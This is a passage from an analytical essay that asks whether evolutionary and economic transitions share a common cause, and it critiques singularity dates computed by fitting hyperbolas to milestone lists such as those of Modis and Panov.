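
where W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the amount of land and L is the number of workers. The number α measures how much wages fall when more people work the same land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it from the Black Death, which suddenly reduced the population for reasons unrelated to wages, and got 0.7. If the population halves and productivity stays the same, wages then rise by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 62 percent.

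Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels, so productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. Later in the seventeenth century, population and wages rose together, which is possible in the model only if productivity rose. The most likely date for the break in productivity growth is 1600, but this is uncertain, and the simplest model gives a 59 percent probability that it came before 1640.

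How much growth sped up again in the nineteenth century depends on the version of the model. The table shows productivity growth per decade:

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital and changes in population | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With land also becoming less important | 0% | 2% | 5% |

After 1810, productivity doubles about every 36 years in the first version and about every 140 years in the third. The third is the most realistic because steam engines ran on coal, whereas earlier economies got most of their energy from land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the importance of land in production fell by about half between 1760 and 1860. Extra workers then lowered wages less, so slower productivity growth is enough to explain why wages rose. The switch to coal still made output grow faster, but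 the third version doesn't include this effect in productivity growth.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the date of the first break, allowing any decade between 1550 and 1800, but they fixed the second at 1810. Their results therefore can't show whether growth jumped around 1810 or increased over several decades. Estimates differ greatly even for England. Gregory Clark's series implies that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it was 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500.

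If they are right, English productivity departed from its earlier trend, but only gradually. In the simplest version, it grew by 4 percent a decade after 1600, about as much as temporary shocks typically moved it up or down, so nobody could have recognised the change within a decade or two. But by 1810 productivity had more than doubled, while random drift of the earlier size would typically have changed it by only about 14 percent, so the change counts as a discontinuity on a scale of centuries.

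The evidence for a lasting change in the growth rate is stronger for industry than for farming. World population growth sped up in all the published figures, and Roodman reports that output per person in the United States has grown an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, doubling about every 41 years. It is less certain that the change is permanent, because two centuries is short compared with the farming era. The move from energy grown on land to coal also supports calling industry a new way of organising production.

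A critical threshold is harder to demonstrate. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that Britain industrialised because its high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. This implies a kind of threshold, since a machine that replaces workers only pays for itself if wages are high enough relative to its running costs. But Allen uses growth in the seventeenth century to explain the high wages of the eighteenth, so this threshold can't explain how growth began.

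## Whether the transitions are events of one kind

Anyone who extends a series of past transitions into the future assumes that something connects them. Suppose a town suffers a flood, then a fire 40 years later, a bank failure 20 years after that, and an epidemic ten years after the bank failure. The gaps halve each time, but unless the four disasters have a common cause, nobody should expect a fifth five years after the epidemic.

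Farming, steam power and the first replicating molecules have little in common on the surface. Some researchers think a deeper similarity links such transitions, while others think the transitions resulted from luck or changes in the Earth's environment.

### Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list

In their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made the best-known attempt to treat the turning points of life as a single subject. The table below lists their eight transitions, as given in *Early evolution without a tree of life*. The last column applies a test that the biologist Matthew Herron proposed later, which is whether the transition produced a new kind of evolutionary individual, meaning a unit that natural selection can act on.

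| Before | After | New kind of individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating molecules | Molecules in compartments | Yes |
| Separate genes | Chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA | DNA and protein | No |
| Prokaryotes (simple cells such as bacteria) | Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | Yes |
| Asexual populations | Sexual populations | In most cases, no |
| Single-celled organisms | Multicellular organisms | Yes |
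| Solitary animals | Colonies, such as those of ants | Yes |
| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No |

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry acknowledged that the transitions were very different events but thought they had features in common. The most important was that things which could once reproduce alone could afterwards reproduce only as part of a larger whole. For example, the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from free-living bacteria. Some transitions also led to a division of labour, and some created new ways of passing on information.

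The biologist David Queller suggested in a 1997 review of the book that it was really two books, one about inheritance and the other about cooperation. Szathmáry came to describe it the same way. A slide in Szathmáry (2019), *Major transitions 2.0 and human origins and evolution*, is headed "Two books in one".

He had already revised the theory in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015), which keeps both strands but has only seven transitions. He now counted sex as part of the origin of eukaryotes, and the acquisition of plastids, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis, as a separate transition. Szathmáry also adopted Queller's distinction between fraternal transitions, in which similar units join, as cells do in a body, and egalitarian transitions, in which unlike units join, as two microbes did to form the first eukaryote.

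### Disputes about what belongs on the list

The philosophers O'Malley and Powell (2015), in *Major problems in evolutionary transitions*, objected that the theory combined different types of event and overlooked some of the most important ones, including the rise in atmospheric oxygen caused by photosynthesis. They also objected that it grouped events that happened once, such as the origin of eukaryotes, with events that happened many times, such as the origin of multicellular life.

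Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, agrees that the list lacks unity and proposes to fix it by applying his test strictly. He compares this to astronomers defining "planet" in 2006 and excluding Pluto. The test removes the genetic code, sex and language from the list. It adds plastids, close partnerships between species, such as lichens, and colonial animals, such as the Portuguese man o' war. Photosynthesis remains excluded, however much it changed the world, because it did not create a new kind of individual. Herron regards importance as a possible result of a transition, and one that people can judge only afterwards.

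In *Problems with major transitions*, a reply to Herron's blog, O'Malley and Powell point out that his rule would admit thousands of events, perhaps millions, most of them of little general interest. They would rather have a list that explains how life came to be organised as it is, even if it includes several kinds of event. They also argue that a general theory has to be about events that recur. Herron had already disputed this in *Time for a revision?*, one of the posts they were replying to. He argued that nobody knows which events could only have happened once, since another lineage might have produced something like eukaryotes if the first had not.

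Neither side's list would help someone who wants to forecast a singularity. Herron's transitions belong together, but they don't form a single sequence, and most of them did not lead to humans. For instance, the ancestors of plants acquired their plastids more than a billion years ago, while an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a similar structure only 90 to 140 million years ago. These transitions are of the same kind, but the gap between them doesn't help predict when the next will happen. Herron's list would also exclude farming and industry. A list based on importance could include them, but its entries would have only their large consequences in common.

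In *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, Turney (2018) proposes five conditions for transitions in both biology and culture: reproduction, heritable variation, differences in reproductive success, cooperation between parts, and the ability of things to split or to fuse into larger wholes. He checks them against seven of the 1995 transitions, seven in human culture, and the origin of language, and finds that they can account for all fifteen. But he leaves aside what would make a transition probable and looks only for what makes one possible, so evolving populations could meet all five conditions for a billion years without a transition.

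The transitions may also resemble one another more in their effects than in their causes. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* emphasises that each one changed what could evolve next, though the pressures behind it could be ordinary. Genes may have joined into chromosomes because linked genes are copied at the same time and reach the same offspring. Chromosomes made complex networks of genes possible only later. These effects on later evolution explain why some transitions had to come before others, but not how long each one took.

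### Solé's comparison with phase transitions

The physicist and biologist Ricard Solé has looked to physics for what the transitions have in common. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (Solé, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) discusses the suggestion that major evolutionary transitions correspond to phase transitions. Its main example is the Ising model, which represents a piece of iron as a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down.

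The model leaves out almost every detail of a real magnet, yet it predicts very accurately how magnets behave near the critical temperature. Systems made of different materials can follow the same laws near a critical point, which physicists call universality. If evolution also has critical points, its outcomes might depend less on historical accident than many biologists think.

The best-supported case is Eigen's error threshold, the limit on how long a molecule can be before copying errors destroy its sequence. Physicists have shown that Eigen's model is mathematically equivalent to a form of the Ising model. Solé and colleagues illustrate three other innovations with models that have a phase transition:

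- Living things came to use only one of the two mirror-image forms of many molecules. A small initial imbalance could have grown until one form took over, just as a cooling magnet settles on up or down.
- Self-sustaining sets of reactions could have appeared once enough reactions were possible, as Kauffman proposed.
- Early cells may have exchanged genes freely at first and later passed them on mainly to their descendants.

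All three results are about models of early life. Solé and colleagues claim only that several innovations "seem to be associated" with this kind of change, and they leave to future work a theory that would prove natural selection is the only force that can generate complex life.

*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* treats major transitions as phase transitions in the technical sense. In its theory, a transition occurs when the grand potential, a thermodynamic quantity, is the same for the lower-level units, such as molecules, as for the higher-level ones, such as cells. The theory also requires a critical "biological temperature", because the larger units can survive only if life is robust enough against random disturbances. A forecaster using this theory would have to measure the biological temperature of, say, a farming society and show that it was approaching a critical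 value.

Even a complete mapping would not be enough to date the next transition. A magnet and an epidemic both have critical points, but a magnet's Curie temperature cannot be used to predict when an epidemic will start, because each system has its own control parameter, which changes at its own speed. A forecaster would need one control parameter that rose through all the transitions, and its value at each one.

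### Chaisson's energy rate density

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has proposed a quantity that could play this role. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), he measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per second per gram of its mass. The Sun, for example, gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts and has a mass of about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, so its energy rate density is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, or 2 ergs per second per gram in Chaisson's units.

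The table converts his figures to watts per kilogram. Those for human societies come from Chaisson (2014), *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*.

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Recently evolved plants | 1 |
| Animals, from fish to birds | 0.3 to 10 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 4 |
| Early farmers | 10 |
| Average person today | 50 |
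| People in the most developed countries | 200 |
| Jet aircraft | 3,000 |

The values rise in roughly the order these things appeared. Chaisson prefers this measure to ones based on information because scientists can define and measure energy in the same way for a star, a plant or a city.

However, the measure ranks some things oddly. A jet aircraft scores 15 times as high as the richest societies, even though those societies build and operate jet aircraft. Chaisson accepts that machines may be among the most complex systems known, but much simpler things also score highly. A candle that weighs 50 grams and burns at 80 watts scores 1,600 watts per kilogram, about 30 times as much as the average person today. The Sun's score will be about 60 times higher when it is an ageing red giant. Chaisson regards this as a real gain in complexity, because temperature and composition will vary more steeply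 inside the star.

Much of the apparent rise from animals to modern society also depends on what counts as part of the system. Chaisson estimates that the average person today uses 2,600 watts, including the energy that runs vehicles, factories and homes. Dividing this by his figure of 50 watts per kilogram gives a mass of 52 kilograms, roughly that of a human body. So he counts the energy that machines use but leaves out their mass. If he also counted each person's share of machines, buildings and roads, and that share weighed ten tonnes, the figure would be about 0.26 watts per kilogram, lower than a plant's.

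Even if the measure is sound, it doesn't identify any thresholds. Energy use per person rose by a factor of about 2.5 from hunter-gatherers to early farmers, and by a factor of about three from early farmers to the first industrial societies. Chaisson doesn't claim that farming had to begin at a particular value, or that another transition will begin at some higher one. He is sceptical of forecasting in general because evolution always involves chance. He does expect something to eventually replace humans as the most complex system known, but considers the coming technological singularity no more significant than many earlier turning points.

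### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed a very different account in 1983, in which the major steps towards humans were lucky accidents. He began by noting that humans appeared about 5 billion years after the Earth formed, roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. Evolution and the burning of a star are unrelated processes, so it would be a surprising coincidence if they took similar amounts of time.

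If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, we should probably have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, so it never appears on most suitable planets. But we could only find ourselves on one of the rare planets where it appeared in time, and there it would probably have appeared late.

He explained the long delay by supposing that evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available. When all the hard steps are completed in time, they take about equally long on average, even if some are much harder than others. For example, if many people each had an hour to guess a six-digit code and then an eight-digit code, trying one random number per second, the first code would normally take 12 days on average and the second more than three years. Only about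 one person in 15 million would guess both within the hour. Those who did would have spent an average of about 20 minutes on each code, with about 20 minutes left over.

The reason is that a very unlikely event has almost the same chance of happening in any minute of the hour. The moments of success are therefore like points scattered at random along a line, and on average such points divide the line into equal parts. More generally, if there are n hard steps with low rates λ_1 to λ_n, the probability of completing them all by time t is approximately

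P(t) = λ_1·λ_2·…·λ_n·t^n / n!.

The rates determine how rare success is, but they have almost no effect on when the steps occur on planets that succeed. If such a planet remains habitable for a period L and success takes n steps, the average gap between steps and the average time left after the last one are both L/(n + 1).

Carter thought about half of the habitable period remained, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later climate models indicated that the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years. If the habitable period is 5.2 billion years, four steps would leave 1.04 billion years on average, which fits the models well. Other estimates range from four to six steps, and as many as twelve are still statistically possible.

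Hard steps tend to be evenly spaced. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) checked this against the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and our own species. Gaps between these origins average 840 million years, and the longest are only two to three times the shortest. The gaps do not show the rapid shortening that forecasts of a singularity depend on.

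The model also gives no reason to expect another step soon. Observers can only exist where all the earlier steps succeeded, but this selection effect doesn't apply to future steps. If the next step is as hard as the earlier ones, it will probably not happen before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The model allows easy steps, which happen quickly once they are possible, but it doesn't specify how they are spaced.

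### How unlikely the steps were

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, used the dates of past transitions to estimate how unlikely they were. Their main analysis covers the origins of life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence. They assumed that each transition had a constant chance of happening per unit of time once the previous one had occurred, and corrected for the fact that we could only observe a history in which all of them happened in time.

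The correction is easiest to see with a single step. If β is the average time the step would take and L is the time available, the likelihood of seeing it happen at time t is

(1/β)·e^(−t/β) / (1 − e^(−L/β)).

Suppose that a step happened 2 billion years into a period of 5 billion. If β is 100 million years, the likelihood is about 0.00000002 per billion years. If β is 10 billion years, it is 0.21, and it falls only to 0.20 as β goes to infinity. The date is therefore strong evidence against a very fast step, but we can't use it to tell a slow step from an almost impossible one.

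Snyder-Beattie and colleagues started by letting each β range from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^19 years, and gave every power of ten in that range the same weight. The table shows how much weight fell on values that would give intelligent life more than a 1 percent chance of evolving on Earth in time.

| Transitions included | Weight before using the dates | Weight after using the dates |
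|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

With all four transitions, 89 percent of the weight is on values that make the chance less than one in 10^24.

That last figure depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the dates fit long and extremely long times equally well, so the upper limit they chose determines how much weight the extreme values get. They argue that only an unreasonably low limit would reverse the conclusion. For example, in the version with three transitions, the limit on the average time would have to be about 40 billion years or less to put even 10 percent of the weight on a better than 10 percent chance of intelligent life. But they justify a higher limit by pointing to how little anyone knows about these events.

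The result also depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This would favour fast steps and largely undo the result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the assumption here because it would also favour any theory, however bizarre, that implied enough observers.

Evidence that a transition happened twice independently would be more decisive, because it would show that the transition was not extremely unlikely. Multicellular life, for instance, has evolved more than 40 times, so it cannot have been astronomically unlikely.

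### Waiting for the environment

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. The main evidence that a step was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, and they offer three other explanations for this. Other lineages may have taken the step but died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The first lineage to succeed may have occupied the available habitats and kept others from taking the step. Or it may have destroyed the conditions that made the step possible. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, and life probably could not have started in those conditions.

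*Paulinella* shows how easily the first of these could happen. Only three photosynthetic species of this amoeba are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a separate case.

Mills and colleagues suggest that the steps took so long because each had to wait until the environment allowed it, not because they were improbable. The air contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's level. The Earth has therefore been reliably habitable for humans for only about the last 9 percent of its history. Open fires, and so any industry based on burning fuel, need about 88 percent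 of today's level, which the air probably reached at around the same time.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of this idea. In their variant, land vertebrates could not appear until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not appear until land vertebrates did. This made faster steps more plausible, but more than 60 percent of the weight still fell on values that gave intelligent life less than a one in 10^12 chance. Here too, that share depends on the range of values they started with.

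Oxygen explains why some steps could not have come earlier, but not why they came when they did. By Mills and colleagues' figures, there was enough oxygen for eukaryotes by about 2.2 billion years ago, some 550 million years before the oldest clear eukaryotic fossils, which are about 1.65 billion years old. The amount the first animals needed is essentially unknown, and rising oxygen can't explain the timing of the first two steps, which happened before there was any. Mills and colleagues suggest other conditions, such as cooler seas or more dry land. They describe their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved it.

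On their account, a forecast would need to identify the condition that is holding back the next transition and measure how fast it is changing. The gaps between past transitions would help little, because oxygen took about 2 billion years to rise from a trace to its present level for geological and biological reasons unrelated to the factors in later transitions, such as the price of coal in eighteenth-century Britain.

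### Links among the human transitions

The same reasoning applies to farming and industry. People began farming independently in several parts of the world, including northern China and eastern North America, so farming was not a hard step. Industrialisation is more difficult to judge because it spread from Britain. It could have been an unlikely accident, or several countries could have been likely to industrialise on their own but copied Britain first.

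The human transitions also have a more plausible common driver than the biological ones: feedback between population and invention. If this feedback led to farming and then to industry, the time between them might help predict what comes next. But it requires people who can copy one another's inventions, so it can't explain the timing of the first cells or the first animals. A forecaster who relies on it has to exclude those transitions and has very few cases left. Bellina and colleagues' model, in which new things arise from combinations of old ones, is more general, but it doesn't include a specific mechanism linking cells to steam engines.

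## Lists of milestones and the dates computed from them

Some forecasters use only the dates of the transitions, not their causes. They list milestones of cosmic, biological and human history, notice that the gaps between them shrink, and calculate when the gaps would reach zero. Ray Kurzweil made such lists famous, and the same method gives a date of 2027 for Panov's list.

### Two lists

Kurzweil took one of his lists from Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) prints all 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He had compiled the list about twenty years earlier from thirteen sets of data, one of which came from a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist. Most of the milestones are clusters of events with an averaged date, which is why the list puts the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs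 at 55 million years ago, about 11 million years too late.

Panov worked separately in Moscow, mostly from Russian books. The last of his twenty entries is the collapse of the Communist bloc. The table compares parts of the two lists:

| Modis | Panov |
|---|---|
| Origin of life, 4 billion years ago | Origin of life, 4 billion years ago |
| First complex cells, oxygen in the air, 2 billion | Oxygen crisis, 1.5 billion |
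| First flowering plants, 139 million | (no equivalent) |
| Extinction of the dinosaurs, first primates, 55 million | Extinction of the dinosaurs, 66 million |
| First stone tools, 2.2 million | First stone tools, 2.0 to 1.6 million |
| Domestication of fire, 325,000 | Fire, 700,000 to 600,000 |
| (no equivalent) | Symmetrical stone tools, 400,000 |
| Farming, 11,000 | Farming, 12,000 to 9,000 |
| Printing press, discovery of the New World, about 1460 | Printing, first manufacturing, 1450 to 1550 |
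| Transistor, nuclear energy, structure of DNA, 1950 | Information revolution, 1950 |
| Internet, human genome, 1995 | Collapse of the Communist bloc, 1991 |

In the list that Modis printed in 2024, farming is 19,200 years old and techniques for starting fire are 11,000 years old. An earlier version gave farming the same date. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) attributes that to a misprint and gives farming the more recent date. The forecast is the same either way, because the calculation uses only the dates, not the events attached to them.

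### From the list to a curve

The analyst first measures the gap from each event to the next, then divides one by the gap to get a rate in milestones per year. On Modis's list, complex cells appeared 2 billion years after life did, so the rate at the origin of life was one milestone per 2 billion years. The industrial revolution came 125 years before the cluster that includes electricity, cars and aircraft, so the rate at that point was one per 125 years. The analyst then looks for a formula that closely fits all the rates and finds the date at which it gives an infinite rate.

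Korotayev, a Moscow scholar of Big History, did this for both lists. If t is the calendar year and y is the number of milestones per year, the best formulas are

y = 2.054/(2029 − t) for Modis's list, and

y = 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's.

R squared, the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, is 0.999 for both. Korotayev had doubted the lists and still disagrees with many of their descriptions and dates. He began to take them seriously when he found that two men had produced almost the same curve without using any of the same references.

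Both formulas in effect divide 2 by the number of years left before the singularity to get the number of milestones per year. Milestones therefore come about once a century when 200 years remain, once in a thousand years when 2,000 remain, and once in a billion years when 2 billion remain.

This acceleration is hyperbolic, not exponential as Kurzweil calls it, because the doubling time has shrunk. On Modis's list, the rate of milestones took 2 billion years to double after life began, but more than doubled in the 125 years after the industrial revolution. If it had kept doubling every 2 billion years, it would now be one milestone per 500 million years.

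The confusion between exponential and hyperbolic growth may arise because Modis plots his data against the number of the milestone (first, second, third) instead of the year. On that scale, the early growth is exponential because each step multiplies the rate by roughly the same factor. The same growth is hyperbolic when plotted against the year, because each step also takes less time than the last.

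### How the choice of events can produce the curve

A list maker who simply pays less attention to the distant past will produce the same curve. Suppose that an author picks events so that each lies half as far back as the one before. The table shows part of such a list for an author writing in 2000 and for another writing in 1500:

| Years before writing | Gap to next event | Author in 2000 | Author in 1500 |
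|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1,600 | Fall of Bronze Age kingdoms, 1200 BCE | Babylonian law, 1700 BCE |
| 1,600 | 800 | Decline of Rome, 400 CE | Roman expansion, 100 BCE |
| 800 | 400 | Mongol conquests, 1200 | Spread of Islam, 700 |
| 400 | 200 | Telescope, 1600 | First Crusade, 1100 |
| 200 | 100 | Steam power, 1800 | Mechanical clocks, 1300 |
| 100 | 50 | Electricity, 1900 | Early Renaissance, 1400 |
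| 50 | | Computers, 1950 | Printing press, 1450 |

Each gap is half the time from the event to the year of writing, so the rate is always 2 divided by that time. The first author's rates follow y = 2/(2000 − t) exactly, and the second's follow y = 2/(1500 − t). Both authors would find a perfect fit, with a constant of 2 and a singularity in the year they were writing. This would happen whether or not history had accelerated, because every period has enough notable events to fill a row.

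If the time from each event to the singularity is a fraction r of the time from the previous event, the constant is 1/(1 − r). An author who prefers a denser list, with a fraction of two-thirds, gets a constant of 3. Korotayev's constants for the Modis and Panov lists correspond to fractions of 0.51 and 0.47.

The constant's value of 2 is also partly a matter of convention, because it depends on where in each gap the analyst places the rate. Korotayev places it at the start. In the halving example, placing it in the middle would give a constant of 1.5 and placing it at the end would give 1, but the singularity would fall in the same year. Korotayev mentions in a note that Alexey Fomin, who checked the calculations, got a constant closer to 1 when he used the middle.

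Real lists follow the halving rule only roughly, so the singularity date computed from them can differ from the year of writing by a few decades. The last gap in Modis's list, from 1950 to 1995, is 45 years, whereas exact halving towards 2000 would make it 25. The longer gap lowers the most recent rate of milestones, which makes the computed date later.

The high R squared can't rule out this explanation. The rates on Modis's list span eight powers of ten, so even large errors hardly affect R squared. For example, the formula gives about 102 million years between the first mammals and the first flowering plants, but the list has 71 million. R squared also barely depends on the singularity date. Refitting the constant to Modis's dates gives an R squared of 0.9989 for a singularity in 2029, 0.9986 for 2000 and 0.9981 for 2100. The sum of squared errors is about 70 percent larger for 2100 than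 for 2029, so the data fit 2029 better, but an R squared of 0.999 doesn't show this difference.

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) applied the selection argument to Modis's data. It showed that if a list maker scatters events evenly along a timeline marked 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago, the gaps between events must be proportional to their age. A straight line through Modis's gaps on linear axes had an R squared of only 0.7. The post suggested that people choose such a timeline because they group older events together. Someone living in 1600 would have listed many great events of the previous century, but a modern author reduces them to "the Reformation" while listing radio, television, flight, nuclear weapons and the Internet separately.

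The procedure in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) may strengthen this effect. Modis sorts 128 events from the human past into time bins that grow geometrically with distance from the present, and takes the peak of each cluster as a milestone. If each bin were twice as long as the next more recent one and contained one cluster, the milestones would follow the halving rule automatically.

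### Equal memory for unequal periods

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber chose milestones so that each falls about half as long before 2040 as the previous one. He measures this time in lifetimes of 80 years. In his list, modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040. The bow and arrow came at 256 lifetimes, farming at 128 and the first high civilisations at 64. The series continues through ancient Greece, printing in China and the Renaissance to the industrial revolutions. He allows each date an error of not much more than 10 percent.

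He then warns readers not to trust it. He was born in 1963, hoped to see the singularity, and might not live long past 2040, so he had a motive to notice patterns that fitted that hope. He also imagines a historian in 1525 who considers printing in Europe (around 1444), the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. Each gap is half the previous one, so the series converges in 1540. Korotayev's method would give this historian a constant of exactly 2.

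Schmidhuber suggests that individual memory, and the history books of whole societies, devote equal space to ever longer stretches of the past. Events from two to four lifetimes ago get about as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago, so only a few of the older ones are remembered. To people in any century, important events would then seem to come faster towards the present, which could explain why there have always been prophets of an approaching end.

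In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum pointed out a related problem with one of Kurzweil's charts, which plots the time to the next event against the number of years before the present. The line seemed to put the singularity in the immediate future instead of 40 years away. Kurzweil replied by email that a chart with two logarithmic axes can't validly be extended, and that a valid chart shows exponential growth along an ordinary time axis. He was right about the axes, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present never reaches the present. But his data don't meet his own standard, because they grow hyperbolically along an ordinary time axis.

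In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin would have found a singularity in 1800 if he had drawn the same chart. With Modis's list, however, Franklin would have put the singularity in about 2089, using a constant of 2 and the last complete gap, the 314 years from the Renaissance to the industrial revolution. Kelly's claim would hold only if Franklin had chosen events that seemed important in 1800, as Schmidhuber's historian did for 1525.

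### Replies to the objection

Modis himself raised the problem of fading memory in a 2012 book chapter, over his editor's objections. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. Modis now answers that people are unlikely to forget the greatest milestones, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which is too short a period for people to forget them.

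This helps only a little, because over five centuries people can merge several great events into one even if they don't forget them. For example, Modis's Renaissance milestone combines the printing press, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method, which an author in 1700 might well have listed separately.

Korotayev's main argument is that the lists are independent. He finds only one milestone with the same name and date on both, and calls the match between them "really weak" for most of the period between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans. Although the exact dates differ, at least sixteen of Panov's twenty entries name something that Modis also names, such as the first stone tools, burial of the dead, farming, writing, the Buddha, the fall of Rome and the printing press. Panov and Modis read different books, but those books described much the same turning points.

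Even two lists with no events in common could share a bias. If both authors divided the past into periods that were longer the further back they went, both would get a constant near 2 and a date near their own time. Agreement between the lists would show only that the result did not depend on one person's tastes.

Another reply draws on events too old for anyone to remember. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) points out that meteorites, volcanoes and drifting continents have disturbed life for 4 billion years, yet the great transitions came as if on a schedule. He concludes that the crises arose mainly within the living world and that outside shocks can't explain them.

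Geologists dated these events independently of human memory, but the list makers still chose among them. Palaeontologists usually count five great mass extinctions since the Cambrian, and Panov's list uses two. The biological entries also follow our own ancestry, from mammals to primates, apes and humans. An author who traced the ancestors of cows could find just as many branchings in the same period. Better dates don't solve this problem. For another of his charts, *Countdown to Singularity*, Kurzweil cites research papers on subjects such as traces of early life in Greenland rock, but the objection is to his choice of events.

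A fair test would require fixing a rule for what counts as a milestone before looking at the dates, and then including every event that meets it. Neither Modis nor Panov did this, so the smoothness of the curve is not evidence of a law. History may still have accelerated, and the evidence on recent economic growth shows that some things did speed up.

### Innovation as combination

The lists would be more convincing if a plausible mechanism predicted the curve. Bellina and colleagues base their model of combined innovations on Kauffman's "adjacent possible", which is everything one step away from what already exists.

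Three elements can produce seven combinations, if single elements count as well as pairs and the full set. Ten elements can produce 1,023, and twenty more than a million. The model assumes that larger combinations succeed less often, so it multiplies the number of combinations of i elements by α^i, where α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up all sizes gives approximately

dM/dt = ν·(1 + α)^M,

where M is the number of milestones so far and ν sets the timescale. Each new milestone therefore multiplies the rate by 1 + α. Writing the rate as ρ and ln(1 + α) as β, this becomes

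dρ/dt = β·ρ²,

and its solution is a hyperbola, ρ = 1/[β·(t_c − t)]. Korotayev's constant corresponds to 1/β.

Bellina and colleagues estimate α at 0.670 for Modis's list and 0.837 for Panov's, and interpret it as the share of possible combinations that succeed. But in the halving example, each gap is half of the time remaining, so β is 0.5 and α is about 0.65, close to the value for Modis's list. The model fits a list that follows an arbitrary rule as well as it fits a real one, so a good fit can't show that combination drove the real events.

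The study's data on US patents are its only record of innovation that does not depend on an author's choice of great events, because the patent office records every patent. Patent counts are still an imperfect measure of innovation, since they also reflect changes in the law and in what companies choose to patent. The number of patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, rather than along a hyperbola that would become infinite at a finite date. The study explains this growth by treating patents as combinations of technological codes, and the number of codes grew only linearly until about 1980.

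Only the continuous version of this model becomes infinite at a finite date. In the model's simplest form, every combination has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding per step. Starting from ten elements, the continuous version becomes infinite after 1.4 steps. The stepwise version goes from 10 to about 11, then 13, 22 and 3,900, and the next number has more than 1,000 digits, but it stays finite because each step adds only a finite number of elements.

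Bellina and colleagues use a stepwise version to forecast milestones in about 2045 and 2065. The second falls after the singularity that the continuous version gives for the same data, in 2058, which they take to illustrate that the singularity has no special meaning. However, the stepwise model avoids a singularity only if its steps have a fixed length, and in this forecast each step lasts until the next milestone, so the steps get shorter. The gaps are about 45, 30, 20 and 13 years, each roughly two-thirds of the one before. If the series continued, the gaps would add up to only 133 years, and infinitely many milestones would occur before about 2103.

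### How far the date moves

Bellina and colleagues quote Korotayev's formulas but get different dates when they fit the lists themselves. Panov had also made his own calculation, which he presented in November 2003. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, fitted the same kind of hyperbola to a third list, the phases of technology over the past 40,000 years, with an R squared of 0.99. The results are:

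| List and calculation | Year in which the curve becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| Panov's list, his own calculation | 2004 |
| Panov's list, Korotayev's fit | 2027 |
| Panov's list, Bellina's fit | 2016, give or take 3 years |
| Modis's list, Korotayev's fit | 2029 |
| Modis's list, Bellina's fit | 2058, give or take 18 years |
| Phases of technology, Grinin's fit | Early 22nd century |

Part of the difference for Modis's list comes from a dating error. Modis counts back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues treat his figures as years before 2020. This makes every milestone 20 years too late, so the Internet, for example, moves from 1995 to 2015. With the right starting year, their singularity would fall in about 2038, and their next two milestones in about 2025 and 2045.

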